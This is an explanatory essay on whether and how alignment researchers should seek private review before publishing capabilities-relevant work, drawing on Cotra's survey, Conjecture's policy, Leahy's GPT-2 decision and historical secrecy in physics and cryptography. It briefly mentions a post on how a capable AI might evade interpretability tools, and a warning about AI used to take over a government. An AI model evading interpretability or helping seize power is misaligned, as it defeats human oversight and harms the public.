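The choice of respondents matters more, because Cotra favoured the plan and picked the sample herself. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that an independent party should have run the survey, since Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field and the answers weren't anonymous. A respondent who thought the plan was terrible would have had to tell a major funder. Cotra was also married to Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, and she gave the work of its evaluation team as an example of what she wanted. She disclosed the connection and made the team ineligible for the money.

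All the respondents also had the same one-page summary from the plan's main supporter. If the summary left out a serious danger, many of them could have missed it together, like the readers who share an outlook in the earlier calculation.

The larger difference is that people who had thought about AI strategy for years could answer Cotra's question from general views about whether measurement helps, while our researcher's readers have to work out whether her training procedure is new, whether the saving is real, and what somebody could do with it. A funder can also turn down a proposal that looks dangerous, but the researcher can't take back a post.

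The form of the survey is still worth copying. She could ask each reader for a first instinct, a considered view, and an estimate of how much they are relying on other people's opinions. The last answer would help her judge how independent their verdicts are.

### Five opinions on interpretability research

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions closer to our researcher's subject. According to a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, they wrote the post partly because people on Twitter were worried about H3, the language-model design that drew on interpretability work. They found the opinions too different to combine, so the post presents five of them separately.

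A contributor identified only as Richard would publish almost all of it. He thought the danger was such a minor concern that objections to publishing probably came more from a wish to follow moral rules than from an estimate of the consequences. He was sceptical of inventing new rules for such complicated decisions. He thought there were bigger questions even for people who cared about rules, such as how effective altruists should deal with AI laboratories.

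Stephen Casper, who researches the safety of neural networks, doubted that interpretability was the right category to ask about, because any kind of basic research can have the same risks, and those risks vary widely within interpretability. Many methods that make a network easier to understand also make it worse at its task, and he thought it might be especially important to publish those. He also thought it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does take on risky work should be someone who won't profit from it.

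Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, was more worried. He thought interpretability had done little to advance capabilities because it was still very bad. He guessed that to align a model properly, researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without any training, that performed about as well as GPT-2. He thought existing designs came mostly from guesswork and were probably far from the best possible, so that much understanding would probably let researchers improve them enormously.

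Bushnaq therefore wanted the field to prepare for success. Researchers at different organisations had almost no way to discuss a dangerous insight with some security and trust, so he suggested proper nondisclosure agreements and vetting or, failing that, stronger norms of secrecy and agreements based only on honour. If nobody set these up early, people would have to do it near the end, when time would be most valuable.

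Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, cared less about publication than about which projects people choose and what the field admires. He wanted a large field that values understanding, and would be sad if improving model performance became its highest-status activity. He thought that if publishing a result would do harm, its author should probably have worked on something else. He also thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to our understanding of models. Less direct effects, such as attracting people to the field or giving someone an idea years later, seemed to him too hard to track, and he thought worrying about them mostly paralyses people.

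Soares's answer was the most restrictive. If he had magic powers of coordination, he would build a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing with the outside world. Its members would promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

These people would probably disagree about the training procedure. Richard said "almost all", so he might make an exception for it. Casper's case for publishing is strongest for methods that reduce performance, whereas her method makes training cheaper. It would also be useful to an engineer who never looks inside a model, which is close to what Nanda warned about. Casper and Nanda mainly advise choosing safer projects, but that comes too late for somebody who has finished one. Bushnaq might suggest showing it to a few people who promise to keep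 it secret. Soares would presumably keep it inside his community, but that community didn't exist.

Commenters on the post were just as divided. One thought that publishing should obviously be very good for interpretability's relative progress, because so few people worked on it and so many on capabilities, and that the post's considerations were small by comparison. Another guessed that norms about publishing could change the speed of capabilities research by roughly 10%, which might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. The person they were arguing with accepted that norms could matter a good deal, but thought the proposed ones would do more harm than good because they would also affect interpretability.

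James Payor thought people were publishing too many things they should have kept within a trusted group, and gave Anthropic's work on the inner workings of Transformers as an example. He conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction. Someone replied that LessWrong users underestimate the value of publishing because they imagine a single clean insight will solve interpretability, when it will probably take many people's work.

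Even people who wanted to publish nearly everything could hesitate over an extreme case. Someone asked what such people would do with a tool that explained every mechanism in a network in easily understood terms. The reply was that the case was unclear, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to encourage more of it, and a person with such a tool would basically have solved the problem already.

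### What readers said about particular ideas

Authors often thank people for comments on a draft but rarely say whether any of them advised against posting it. Very few cases show what readers said about a specific idea, and none is a detailed account of a review like our researcher's.

One consultation ended in wider release. A popular LessWrong post argued that AI might be in an "overhang", meaning that somebody could quickly build much stronger systems just by spending more money. The curator deciding whether to promote it worried that this might encourage companies to try. After talking to some more people, the curator concluded that the post added little risk because many people in machine learning already held the view, the post paid unusual attention to safety, and it had already spread well beyond LessWrong. The curator then promoted it. But the post was public before the consultation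 began, and the curator didn't report who was consulted or what each person said.

No author seems to have described a reader who approved on condition that the writer remove something, such as the code or the exact settings. Habryka's answer to Cotra comes closest, since his approval depended on the size of the training runs she would pay for.

Seth Herd delayed openly discussing how to turn language models into agents, but the delay doesn't seem to have involved a reader. He wrote in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* that he had limited his discussion because he considered the approach an infohazard, and that many others had probably done the same. He discussed it openly once programs such as AutoGPT were public and other people were already working on it.

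There are apparently no public examples of ideas that stayed within a small group on a reader's advice. This is unsurprising, because an author who follows that advice has good reason not to mention the idea.

The best-known case of dropping a release comes from a second-hand account by Michaël Trazzi, who says people at MIRI persuaded Connor Leahy not to release a language model he had built in 2019, because it would set a bad precedent. The LessWrong user who gave up an idea after telling a friend about it may also have been advised to, but didn't say what the friend recommended.

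### What one reader found

Beren, the former Conjecture researcher who proposed the four conditions for calling something an infohazard, gave the most useful first-hand account of hearing such ideas. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he recalled that people often told him they had thought of something extremely dangerous that might substantially advance capabilities. When he later learned what the idea was, he found that it had already been in the machine-learning literature for several years. The evidence that it worked was very mixed, which explained why few people used it and why the person who reinvented it hadn't heard of it.

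He blamed this partly on people skipping thorough literature searches. These are tedious, and people who don't intend to pursue an idea because they think it is dangerous have little reason to do one. They therefore never find out that the idea is old or doesn't work, and come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to think of. A search can also miss failures, because researchers can't easily publish a paper saying that something didn't work. Several PhD students may have already tried and abandoned an idea that seems to be missing from the literature.

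Beren didn't count these cases or report what he advised. If they are typical, a reader's most common useful answer may be "people have tried this" rather than a yes or no. That would save our researcher from withholding something already public.

Old ideas can still be harmful, however. A commenter who disagreed with Beren said that if AI still needs some fundamentally new approach, somebody has probably already proposed it and been ignored. The idea might get attention if a leading researcher argued for it in a conference keynote or someone published code that made it easy to use. The commenter also thought Beren's experience was quite different from their own, especially because Beren worked closer to mainstream capabilities research.

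Beren himself doubted that people can judge an idea just by hearing it. Many clever ideas in machine learning fail in practice or stop working in larger models, and some of the best sounded stupid to almost everyone at first. Alignment researchers often lack the time, skill or desire to run the experiments that would show whether an idea works. A reader might therefore mistakenly approve a draft because the idea sounds unlikely to work, or mistakenly object because it sounds powerful.

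Our researcher is better placed than the people he described, because she has tested her procedure in six runs and can show her readers the results. But although he generally disliked secrecy, he made an exception that may apply to her. He wrote that someone who finds a completely new technique that makes training 100 times faster should in general not share it.

### Whether readers usually say yes

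Cotra's survey supports only the claim that most of the senior people who answered her in 2023 favoured paying for measurements of language models. The five opinions suggest that experienced researchers would publish most ordinary interpretability work, though they disagreed about deeper insights. Neither source gives an approval rate for technical ideas submitted for private review, and no one seems to have calculated one.

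Even a complete collection of public accounts of reviews would probably overrepresent approvals. An author whose readers approve can post the idea and thank them, but one whose readers object may say nothing, because even mentioning the review would reveal that there was something to find.

Suppose 20% of authors mention the advice in public when their readers approve, and only 2% do when their readers object. (These numbers are invented too.) Approvals would then make up 91% of the reviews on public record if readers approved half of all drafts, and still 71% if they approved only one draft in five.

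Cotra avoided this problem within her survey by publishing the totals, including the one person who leaned against the programme. But if 25 people had told her to stop, she might have dropped it quietly, and the survey might be less well known because she would have had no launch to explain.

Authors also affect the answers by choosing whom to ask and what to send. Someone eager to post may choose readers who favor publishing, without quite intending to. Anxious beginners may send harmless first projects, which would raise the approval rate, while experienced authors who ask only about their most worrying drafts would lower it.

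Careful readers might approve most drafts because most drafts are harmless. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the training procedure has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and readers recognise half of all dangerous ideas and never stop a harmless one. Such readers would approve 95% of similar drafts, including half of the dangerous ones.

Our researcher will probably get a less favourable answer than she might expect from these numbers. Beren would withhold a large, entirely new speed-up, and John Wentworth would withhold anything that directly advances capabilities. One of the people who thought most ideas on the forums were harmless still urged caution about a training trick that had worked in experiments. All three generally wanted alignment researchers to worry less about publishing, so readers who worry more would probably tell her to wait.

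## Acting on the answer

A reader who advises our independent researcher not to post her training procedure may still be happy for her to post something. She can publish the whole draft, publish part of it, wait, share it only with a named group, or abandon the project. Her readers may feel differently about each option, so she should ask about each one separately.

### Posting everything

If she posts the whole draft, anyone can check the procedure, build on it or discover that it doesn't work, and she gets public credit for it. The risk depends partly on where she posts. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan described four levels of release, from the smallest audience to the largest:

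| Level | Likely audience |
|---|---|
| Private document or preprint | A small circle the author trusts and expects to benefit, usually without newcomers |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Anyone, but probably with a larger share of people who care about alignment than any other public venue |
| arXiv, a site for papers that haven't been through peer review | Academics, who usually don't count blog posts as research |
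| A leading conference | A wider and more varied academic audience, whose attention also helps the author's reputation |

They thought that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers working on similar problems. Many of those researchers presumably read the forums, so sharing her work more widely would add little for alignment, though it might bring her citations or attract newcomers to the field. At a conference or on Twitter, most of her audience would care more about making AI capable than about making it safe.

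A post may reach more people than its writer intended. Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Another forum writer published an argument about the limits of language models, partly because they assumed hardly anyone would read it, and had mixed feelings when it received about 400 karma.

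She can't take a post back either. People may have saved copies, and someone who remembers the method can build it again. Trying to hide something public can also draw more attention to it, as Conjecture warned its staff. She should start at the lowest level that serves her purpose, since she can move up later.

### Posting only the alignment result

Her draft contains a finding about what goes on inside small models and a cheap way to train them. She could post the finding without the code, the change to the training procedure or the graph of the savings. This would remove the striking demonstration that John Wentworth thought most likely to make practitioners pay attention.

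Nobody else could then reproduce her models, so other researchers would have to take the finding partly on trust. She could release a few trained models for them to inspect, after asking a reader whether anyone could work out the procedure from those models.

Thane Ruthenis did something similar in September 2025 with *Research Agenda*. He wants to build a powerful, human-readable model of the world that isn't part of an AI agent with its own goals. He plans to compress a huge and varied body of data until its underlying structure emerges in a form people can understand. The post explains the plan and offers $5 to $100 for useful information or for a flaw that changes his mind. A footnote suggests that people send exfohazardous information, such as ideas for sufficiently powerful compression algorithms, by private message. This lets people criticize the plan in public while keeping the details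 most useful for building the model out of the comments.

Other people may work out what a partial post leaves out. Until the late 1970s the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb was secret, and probably only four governments knew it. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. If our researcher writes that she has left out a training trick for safety reasons, she tells everybody that there is a trick to look for.

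She should also decide beforehand what to say if someone asks about the training. A commenter on Conjecture's policy recommended agreeing on such statements in advance and practising them, because it is hard to judge on the spot how much an answer would reveal. She could say "I'm not releasing the training details for now", which is honest and reveals little.

### Waiting, sharing with a group or stopping

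With the invented numbers used earlier, other researchers would lose about 20 days of work from a three-month delay. The delay would give our researcher time to find out whether the saving shrinks in larger models and whether anyone else publishes the procedure.

A delay is more useful if people know what they are waiting for. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research. A researcher could similarly delay her post until she has the result of one particular test.

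If she shares the procedure with a named group, a few alignment researchers can use and criticise it without it going on the internet. Conjecture let anyone on a secret project propose a new member, and existing members could object. A group with no way to add people would miss what outsiders could contribute. Beren expected trusted insiders to be overloaded with requests to judge ideas, and doubted that most of the insights alignment needs would come from people who were already well known. He pointed out that Einstein was a patent clerk and would have discovered nothing if physicists had shared their theories only with professors at a few elite universities.

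Stopping the project frees her time and keeps her from making the procedure more powerful. But she and her readers still know about it, and nobody gets the easier-to-inspect models. She may also never learn whether the idea was any good. Stopping makes most sense if her readers think further work would itself be dangerous and she has another project of similar value.

### When the readers disagree

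Suppose her three readers are Rosa, Viktor and Ingrid. Rosa would post the whole draft, because most tricks that improve small models don't work in large ones. Viktor would post only the interpretability finding. Ingrid would post nothing, because she has noticed that the procedure also greatly reduces how much data computers have to exchange during training. This might let people train a large model on cheap machines in many places, and governments would find such training hard to monitor.

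The result of a majority vote depends on the question, because two of the three would post something and two would not post everything. If Rosa and Ingrid each prefer Viktor's partial post to the other's choice, it would win a two-way majority vote against either alternative.

If every reader has a veto, Ingrid's opinion alone keeps the draft offline. Suppose each reader independently has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction. With vetoes, three readers would let through 0.1% of dangerous drafts, compared with 2.8% under majority rule. But they would block 27% of harmless drafts, compared with 2.8% under majority rule.

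A veto can also make readers less candid. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* explains the logic with a group of people who could each publish the same risky paper. Someone who favours publication should notice that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others presumably think publishing is a bad idea, which gives her a reason to keep quiet. But if everybody keeps quiet for this reason, their silence isn't evidence of what they think of the paper, so she should trust her own judgement again.

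One stable solution is for each person with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. For 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, if wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding, that rate is about 15%. A harmful paper would then be published 43% of the time, down from 99% if they all followed their first impressions. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

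The same logic applies to Ingrid's veto. Her objection changes the outcome only if Rosa and Viktor both approve, in which case the draft is probably fine. She may therefore decide not to object despite her doubts. Jury experiments have found that people respond to a unanimity rule in roughly this way. Our researcher should ask her readers for opinions and reasons rather than votes.

The weight a lone objection deserves depends on the mistakes readers tend to make. Suppose the partial post had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the review, and two readers approve it while one objects. If each reader has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the chance of danger falls to about 1.2%. But if readers sometimes miss a danger and never object to a harmless draft, as in the earlier calculation, a single objection means the post is certainly dangerous. Real readers are somewhere in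 between. Vague unease may well be a false alarm, but Ingrid has described a specific danger that the others can check and may have missed.

After all three have answered separately, our researcher can ask Ingrid for permission to share her objection with Rosa and Viktor. If they agree that nobody could learn about the data saving from the partial post, the researcher can publish it. If Viktor missed the point the first time and changes his mind, two readers oppose posting anything, and the researcher should hold the draft back. Bostrom and colleagues warned that people often still disagree after sharing their evidence and reasoning.

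Leaving the final decision to the author is risky because she may be the person who most wants to post. One commenter on Conjecture's policy suggested that one person should be responsible for a decision, perhaps with some number of others able to block it together. Our researcher could promise in advance that any two readers can block her post, and that she won't publish it while a specific danger remains unaddressed.

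Co-authors who can't agree might let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues simulated a rule under which the tallest member of the group decides, to show that this helps even if the person is chosen arbitrarily. The rule did nearly as well as having everyone apply a carefully calculated threshold. But the group then depends on one person's judgement, so a well-informed reader would be a better choice than an author chosen arbitrarily.

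### What withholding costs

The harms of withholding a draft are easy to overlook, because nobody sees the mistakes that strangers would have caught or the work they would have built on it. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought that authors take more care over work they know they will publish. Other researchers may waste months repeating an unpublished experiment. Even Conjecture listed avoiding duplicate projects among its reasons for sharing information, and estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and that their entire value comes from being shared.

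Withholding a result is hardest on people without a track record. Publishing is the most obvious way for a newcomer to get an employer's attention, and academic careers depend on it. A reader of the draft could vouch for our researcher without describing the procedure, and she could publish a safer project in the meantime, but she would still lose the credit for what may be her best result.

The field also needs newcomers. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued that machine-learning academics will publish something anyway, so recruiting them to interpretability is better, even if they prefer topics that also help capabilities. Another commenter compared seeking prestige from such people to drinking from a poisoned well, because they would most admire the work that helped them build stronger AI.

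In October 2023, the forum user 307th made a broader complaint in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. ("Timelines" are estimates of how soon very powerful AI will arrive.) Because almost anything can be said to speed up AI, 307th argued, alignment researchers were becoming paralysed and afraid to publish even alignment work. In 307th's view, an individual who withdraws slows only the people who already worry about the risk, whereas a government can slow everyone down. 307th also argued that alignment research gets worse as people avoid promising topics and stop talking freely, and that the people building the most powerful systems never see that research. Like Wentworth, 307th expected the most promising alignment work to bear on capabilities too.

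307th argued that the drawbacks of all this caution outweigh its benefits, but left readers to judge how much it slows AI down, so the comparison is incomplete. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agreed that many of these drawbacks were real but thought people should weigh them case by case. He found these decisions stressful and never knew whether he had made the right ones, but still preferred them to a blanket policy. 307th replied that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes answered that some actions can speed up AI a great deal for a tiny safety benefit, and people won't notice which ones if they refuse to consider the question.

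The post also quotes someone from MIRI who thought, in hindsight, that the institute had been too secretive. MIRI had feared that Nate Soares's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work, but this person thought MIRI had too little evidence for that.

Beren thought strong secrecy norms rest on a mistaken picture of science in which one genius solves the whole problem. In most fields many people build on one another's work, and he expected alignment to need a broad understanding of neural networks, a lot of monitoring software and international regulation. If only people who were already experts in 2012, when a network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, had learned of later advances, almost everybody who has contributed since would have been shut out. Capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers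 and share their work freely, so secrecy makes it even harder for alignment research to keep up.

Others on the forum offered Claude Shannon as a counterexample. He showed that every communication channel has a capacity, measured in bits, and that a message containing less information than that can get through with almost no errors. Nobody else seemed close to this idea, whereas several groups were close to inventing the transistor. One sceptic thought Shannon was just among the first people to face the problem, and that someone else would soon have solved it.

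Our researcher's procedure is probably more like the transistor, because many people are looking for cheaper ways to train models. But if single ideas rarely matter much, withholding one also does little harm. Beren's argument is therefore stronger against a whole field keeping its ideas secret than against one person holding back one draft.

Beren also saw secrecy become a source of status, though he didn't say at which organisations. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Leaders can refuse to explain a decision by saying that the reasons are too dangerous to share, and can use the same excuse to keep staff from comparing notes about bad behaviour. Conjecture, where Beren had worked, told its staff that access to a secret was not a sign of status. Private review at least lets a few people check whether the idea is real.

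The main argument for withholding despite these drawbacks is that our researcher can still post a withheld draft later, but can't recall a posted one. This argument is strongest when the wait is short, because strangers can't correct a draft they haven't seen, and a newcomer may need the credit this year. If she never revisits the decision, withholding becomes permanent too.

### When to reopen the decision

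Conjecture planned to review its secrecy policy every quarter, along with the lists of who knew about each project. Anyone could propose changing a project's level of secrecy. A quarterly review would also suit our researcher, because her readers' promises last three months.

She should look again sooner if somebody else publishes the procedure. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, Byrnes imagines knowing a secret that is a key ingredient of very powerful AI and would also let a colleague work out an alignment idea. He would wait for someone else to publish the secret rather than tell the colleague. He argues that someone will publish it sooner or later, and that until then the colleague can work on something else or plan for each of the possible answers. If a company discovers the secret and keeps it quiet, that company's own safety team can work on the alignment idea.

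One commenter objected that people can't solve an engineering problem they aren't allowed to discuss. Byrnes's essay also gives a reason to be cautious about his own rule. He expects safety researchers to be badly short of time just before powerful AI arrives, because new concepts can take years to develop and spread, however many people work on them. Alignment work that has to wait until someone else publishes the idea may end up in that period. So the rule is safer for an idea with a small or quick use in alignment than for one that would take years to develop.

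Her draft may be unsafe to post even if the procedure has been published elsewhere. If an obscure paper describes the procedure without showing that it works, her measurements could still lead people to try it. But if a large company has released code with the same savings, her draft adds very little, and she can discuss it openly, as Seth Herd did with language-model agents after AutoGPT came out.

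A larger test might show that the saving disappears, or she might get the procedure from a new model running on her own computer by describing the problem. An author's general view of secrecy can also change. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is by someone who used to think openness in building AGI (AI that can do most things people can) was bad for humanity because it would cause a reckless race. The essay warns that a company working in secret might use its AI to take over the government. It is about whole projects rather than single ideas, and nobody seems to have described reopening a decision about a privately reviewed idea in 2025 or 2026.

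If she decides to post, she should first tell the people who reviewed the draft. They may know of something that has changed since they read it, and they need to know when they can discuss it.

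## How often private review took place

Nobody knows how often alignment researchers ask for a private review before posting. Cotra's survey covered opinions about one funding plan, and neither the forums nor any alignment organisation seems to have counted reviews of drafts. The few known cases are mostly from companies. Physicists, cryptographers and microbiologists have also screened papers before publication, and some of them kept better records.

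### Why nobody can give a rate

If a researcher's private reviewers advise her not to post a training procedure and she agrees, the forums will contain no record of the idea or the review. MIRI's staff have presumably made many decisions like this since 2018, when the institute stopped disclosing most of its results by default, but MIRI doesn't seem to have published a total.

Some organisations deliberately hide how many projects they keep secret. In Conjecture's policy, Leahy and colleagues told staff that ideally nobody should know this number unless they needed to. Staff were usually to avoid implying that any infohazards existed, but if asked directly, they should admit to following a secrecy policy and explain why. An employee who followed these rules couldn't tell a survey how often the company had withheld something. One commenter asked for an update after six months, then noticed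 that the update might leak information.

Published posts that were privately reviewed aren't much easier to count, because thanks for "feedback" could refer to anything from spelling corrections to advice against publishing. Conjecture thanks outside commenters for feedback on its policy, and the introduction mentions that reviewers disagreed about some of the content or presentation. That sounds like ordinary criticism of a draft, but a reader couldn't be sure. It is hard to find posts from 2023 to 2026 that clearly thank someone for checking whether publication was safe.

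Counting only published posts also makes private review seem rarer than it is, and the undercount grows as reviewers stop more drafts. Suppose authors write 1,000 drafts and ask for a private review of 50, or 5%. If reviewers stop 30 of those, 970 drafts are published, and only 20 of them, or 2.1%, were reviewed.

### What Conjecture planned and what it reported

Soon after Conjecture started in 2022, Connor Leahy said the company planned to ask outside alignment researchers whether to publish each piece of work. It would also keep its models private by default, and might release some after similar advice. He wanted people to share information deliberately, without making sharing as hard as possible.

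Leahy had come from EleutherAI, an open-source research group, where he had found infohazards tricky to handle because so much of the work was public. He thought its members had still done remarkably well at not promoting every discovery they made. So EleutherAI apparently held some things back too, but he didn't say how many or whether anyone outside the group advised it.

The policy Conjecture published that July required less than Leahy had described. It required outsiders' approval only when a private project was about to become public, so projects that were public from the start didn't need it. Even if everyone followed the policy, there could be far fewer outside reviews than publications.

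In their November retrospective, Leahy and colleagues went through the company's output, including a paper on a new way to divide up a network's internal activity, a post on how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools, and a popular post that described language models as simulators. They didn't identify any of these as a formerly private project or mention an outside vote on one. They said they had spent too long responding to feedback on the interpretability paper and polishing it, but the feedback and polishing seem to have been about the paper's quality.

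By then Conjecture wanted to publish faster, even if some of its work was imperfect or stupid, while still keeping infohazards private. Conversations with interpretability researchers had convinced the company that many short, unpublished experiments should be public. Neel Nanda strongly agreed, and thought a day of interpretability work would probably give him something worth a rough blog post. Ben Pace recalled that when Conjecture's people visited his offices, he mainly recommended that they publish their ideas so that others could evaluate them. This is a rare first-hand account of an outsider advising the company on publishing, but the advice was general and did not concern a particular draft.

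Conjecture's public record contains a plan to review everything and a rule that covered some of it, but no reports of reviews. The company could probably count any reviews that took place by checking its lists of who knew about each project. It could publish how many private projects became public and how many outsiders voted on them without describing the work, but it would have to relax its rule about hiding the number of projects.

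### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic told forum users that it didn't consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It decided case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had "a formal infohazard review procedure" for difficult cases. A LessWrong user who quoted this pointed out that the procedure was much less public than Conjecture's. The same user thought OpenAI was doing something similar, apparently without a written policy.

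The quoted description doesn't cover what makes a case difficult, who reviews it or how often reviewers advise against publishing. Since the procedure is only for difficult cases, even a complete count of these reviews would leave out the times when a researcher and a manager talked briefly and agreed that a paper was fine. The reviewers may all be employees. If so, they would know far more about the company's unpublished work than an outsider could, but they would share its interests and probably many of its assumptions.

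### Leahy's GPT-2 model

The best-documented decision by an individual is Leahy's choice in 2019, three years before he helped start Conjecture, to withhold his language model. That February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI was worried about malicious uses, so it released only a much smaller version and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

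Leahy, then a student, built his own copy of the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he linked to the code and samples of the model's writing, and said that training took about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips. He intended to release the model but invited people to change his mind. In *Addendum* he asked for arguments that he was wrong and promised to change course if they convinced him. He also reported that his model performed significantly worse than OpenAI's, although the two were technically almost identical.

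After talking to people at OpenAI and MIRI, he decided not to release it and explained why in a further post, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He didn't think GPT-2 itself was very dangerous, but he thought somebody would eventually build a model that was, and that researchers needed to get used to being careful before then. He also argued that if outsiders undermined OpenAI's first attempt at caution, other laboratories would have less reason to try it.

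That August, two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they wrote that they had no previous experience with language models, so many other people could presumably do the same. They also argued that models like GPT-2 were the best available tool for detecting text that such models generate. OpenAI released the original in November.

Leahy's decision therefore kept a model of this size from the public for only a couple of months. One team listened to objections and held back while the other went ahead, which is the unilateralist's curse with two teams. His reason for withholding the model still made sense, because he mainly wanted to set a precedent.

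Leahy announced his plan before the conversations that changed his mind, and his code was already public, so his case wasn't quite a private review. If he had asked for feedback privately and said nothing afterwards, nobody could have counted it.

### How someone could count reviews

To estimate how often private review took place, a researcher would first have to separate it from ordinary comments on a draft. Comments would count as private review only if the author had asked whether to publish, even if a commenter mentioned a risk.

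The next step is to choose a sample of posts. It would be better to draw them at random from all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts about AI than to use the *Information Hazards* tag. That tag lists 58 posts, only 21 of them from 2023 to 2025. They are mostly about the idea of dangerous information, and include some on video games, religion and fiction. Someone with a new training method would have no reason to use the tag.

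Reviews are probably more common for some subjects, so the sample should include extra posts about training methods and interpretability, and the final calculation should correct for this. Suppose there are 1,500 posts on those subjects and 13,500 others, and the researcher samples 300 of each. If 8% of the first group and 1% of the second had a review, the average for the sample is 4.5%, but the rate for all 15,000 posts is only 1.7%. (All the numbers in this design are invented.)

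Two people could then read the acknowledgements separately and record whether each one mentions advice about publishing. This would take little work, but it would miss most reviews. If 2% of posts were privately reviewed and a tenth of their authors mentioned it, a random sample of 300 posts would have a 55% chance of containing no mention.

The researcher therefore has to ask the authors. A short survey could cover how many people, if any, they asked for a private review, how long the answers took, what the readers recommended and what the author then did. It shouldn't ask what the idea was. A low response rate would be a serious problem, because authors who had a review might be much more or less likely to answer than others. If 60% of authors reply and 10% of those report a review, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

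The survey also needs a question about ideas that the author never posted. Some people won't want to admit to having any, so the survey could use a standard technique for sensitive questions. Each person privately flips a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. A yes reveals very little about any one person, but the researcher can still estimate how many people had such ideas, because about half the group says yes automatically.

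For example, suppose the question is whether the author has withheld an idea on a reader's advice in the past three years. If p is the true proportion who have, the expected proportion of yes answers is 0.5 + 0.5p. If 56% of 400 authors say yes, the estimate of p is 12%. The disadvantage is a larger margin of error, about 10 percentage points compared with about 3 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly.

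Authors who have never posted anything would still be missing, and some of them may have decided against posting because of a review. The researcher could look for them through training programmes and mentors.

Asking readers as well would provide a check. If all the regular readers together remember 90 requests in a year, and authors usually ask three people, there were about 30 reviews. Readers would also remember ideas that were never posted. Because of their promises, they couldn't name the authors, so nobody could match the two sets of answers, but a large difference between the totals would show that one group was forgetting or hiding something.

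A survey now would depend on people's memories of events up to several years old. Asking for a few details whenever somebody posts, for instance with an optional tick box on the forums' submission page, would be more accurate. That wouldn't record withheld drafts, so the survey would still be necessary.

### The physicists who kept fission papers secret

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt soon collapsed.

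A second attempt in 1940 worked much better because it went through the journals. Henry Smyth described it in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project. Gregory Breit, another physicist, proposed a censorship committee that April, and the National Research Council set one up soon afterwards. When editors had doubts about a paper on uranium, they sent it to Breit, who usually passed it to the five other members of his subcommittee and then told the editor their decision.

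The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth considered it very successful. It was still nominally in effect in June 1945, five years later, but the committee was receiving hardly any papers by then because most American physicists had gone into war work. Smyth didn't say how many papers the committee had examined or stopped. Such a count can mislead, because submissions fell even though physicists had more secrets than ever, which they were no longer sending to journals.

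One of the withheld papers first went through something much like a private review. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, worked out that the common form of uranium could be turned into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also release nuclear energy. According to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Turner sent the paper to Szilard because he thought it was probably too speculative to do any harm but wanted somebody else to judge. Szilard urged him to delay publication, and the *Physical Review* printed the paper in 1946, after plutonium had fuelled the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

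Turner's case supports the advice to ask even when an idea seems harmless, but he had advantages that our researcher lacks. He knew which expert to write to, and Szilard was already working on the same problem. The journal also kept his dated manuscript, so he could still get credit for the idea after the war. Most physicists published through a few journals, whose editors could catch a paper even if its author hadn't thought to ask anyone, whereas authors on the forums can post whenever they like.

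### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In the late 1970s university researchers began to publish important work on cryptography, a field that had mostly belonged to governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, feared this would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981 a study group organised by the American Council on Education recommended a compromise in which authors would voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them, and the agency would quickly point out anything it wanted changed or left out.

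The agency couldn't force an author to agree. The group proposed a five-member advisory committee for disputes, with the agency's director choosing two members and the president's science adviser choosing three. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would damage research.

Some authors did send in papers, and one case shows how such a review can fail when someone with a copy disagrees with the decision. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, complied. But someone else who had received the paper for review gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

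Even an exact count of the papers the agency received wouldn't show how common review was, because authors could publish without asking. The agency also had an unusual conflict of interest, since a good new cipher would make its own work harder. A colleague on a forum normally has less at stake, although a reader at an AI company might want to use an idea they had advised the author to withhold.

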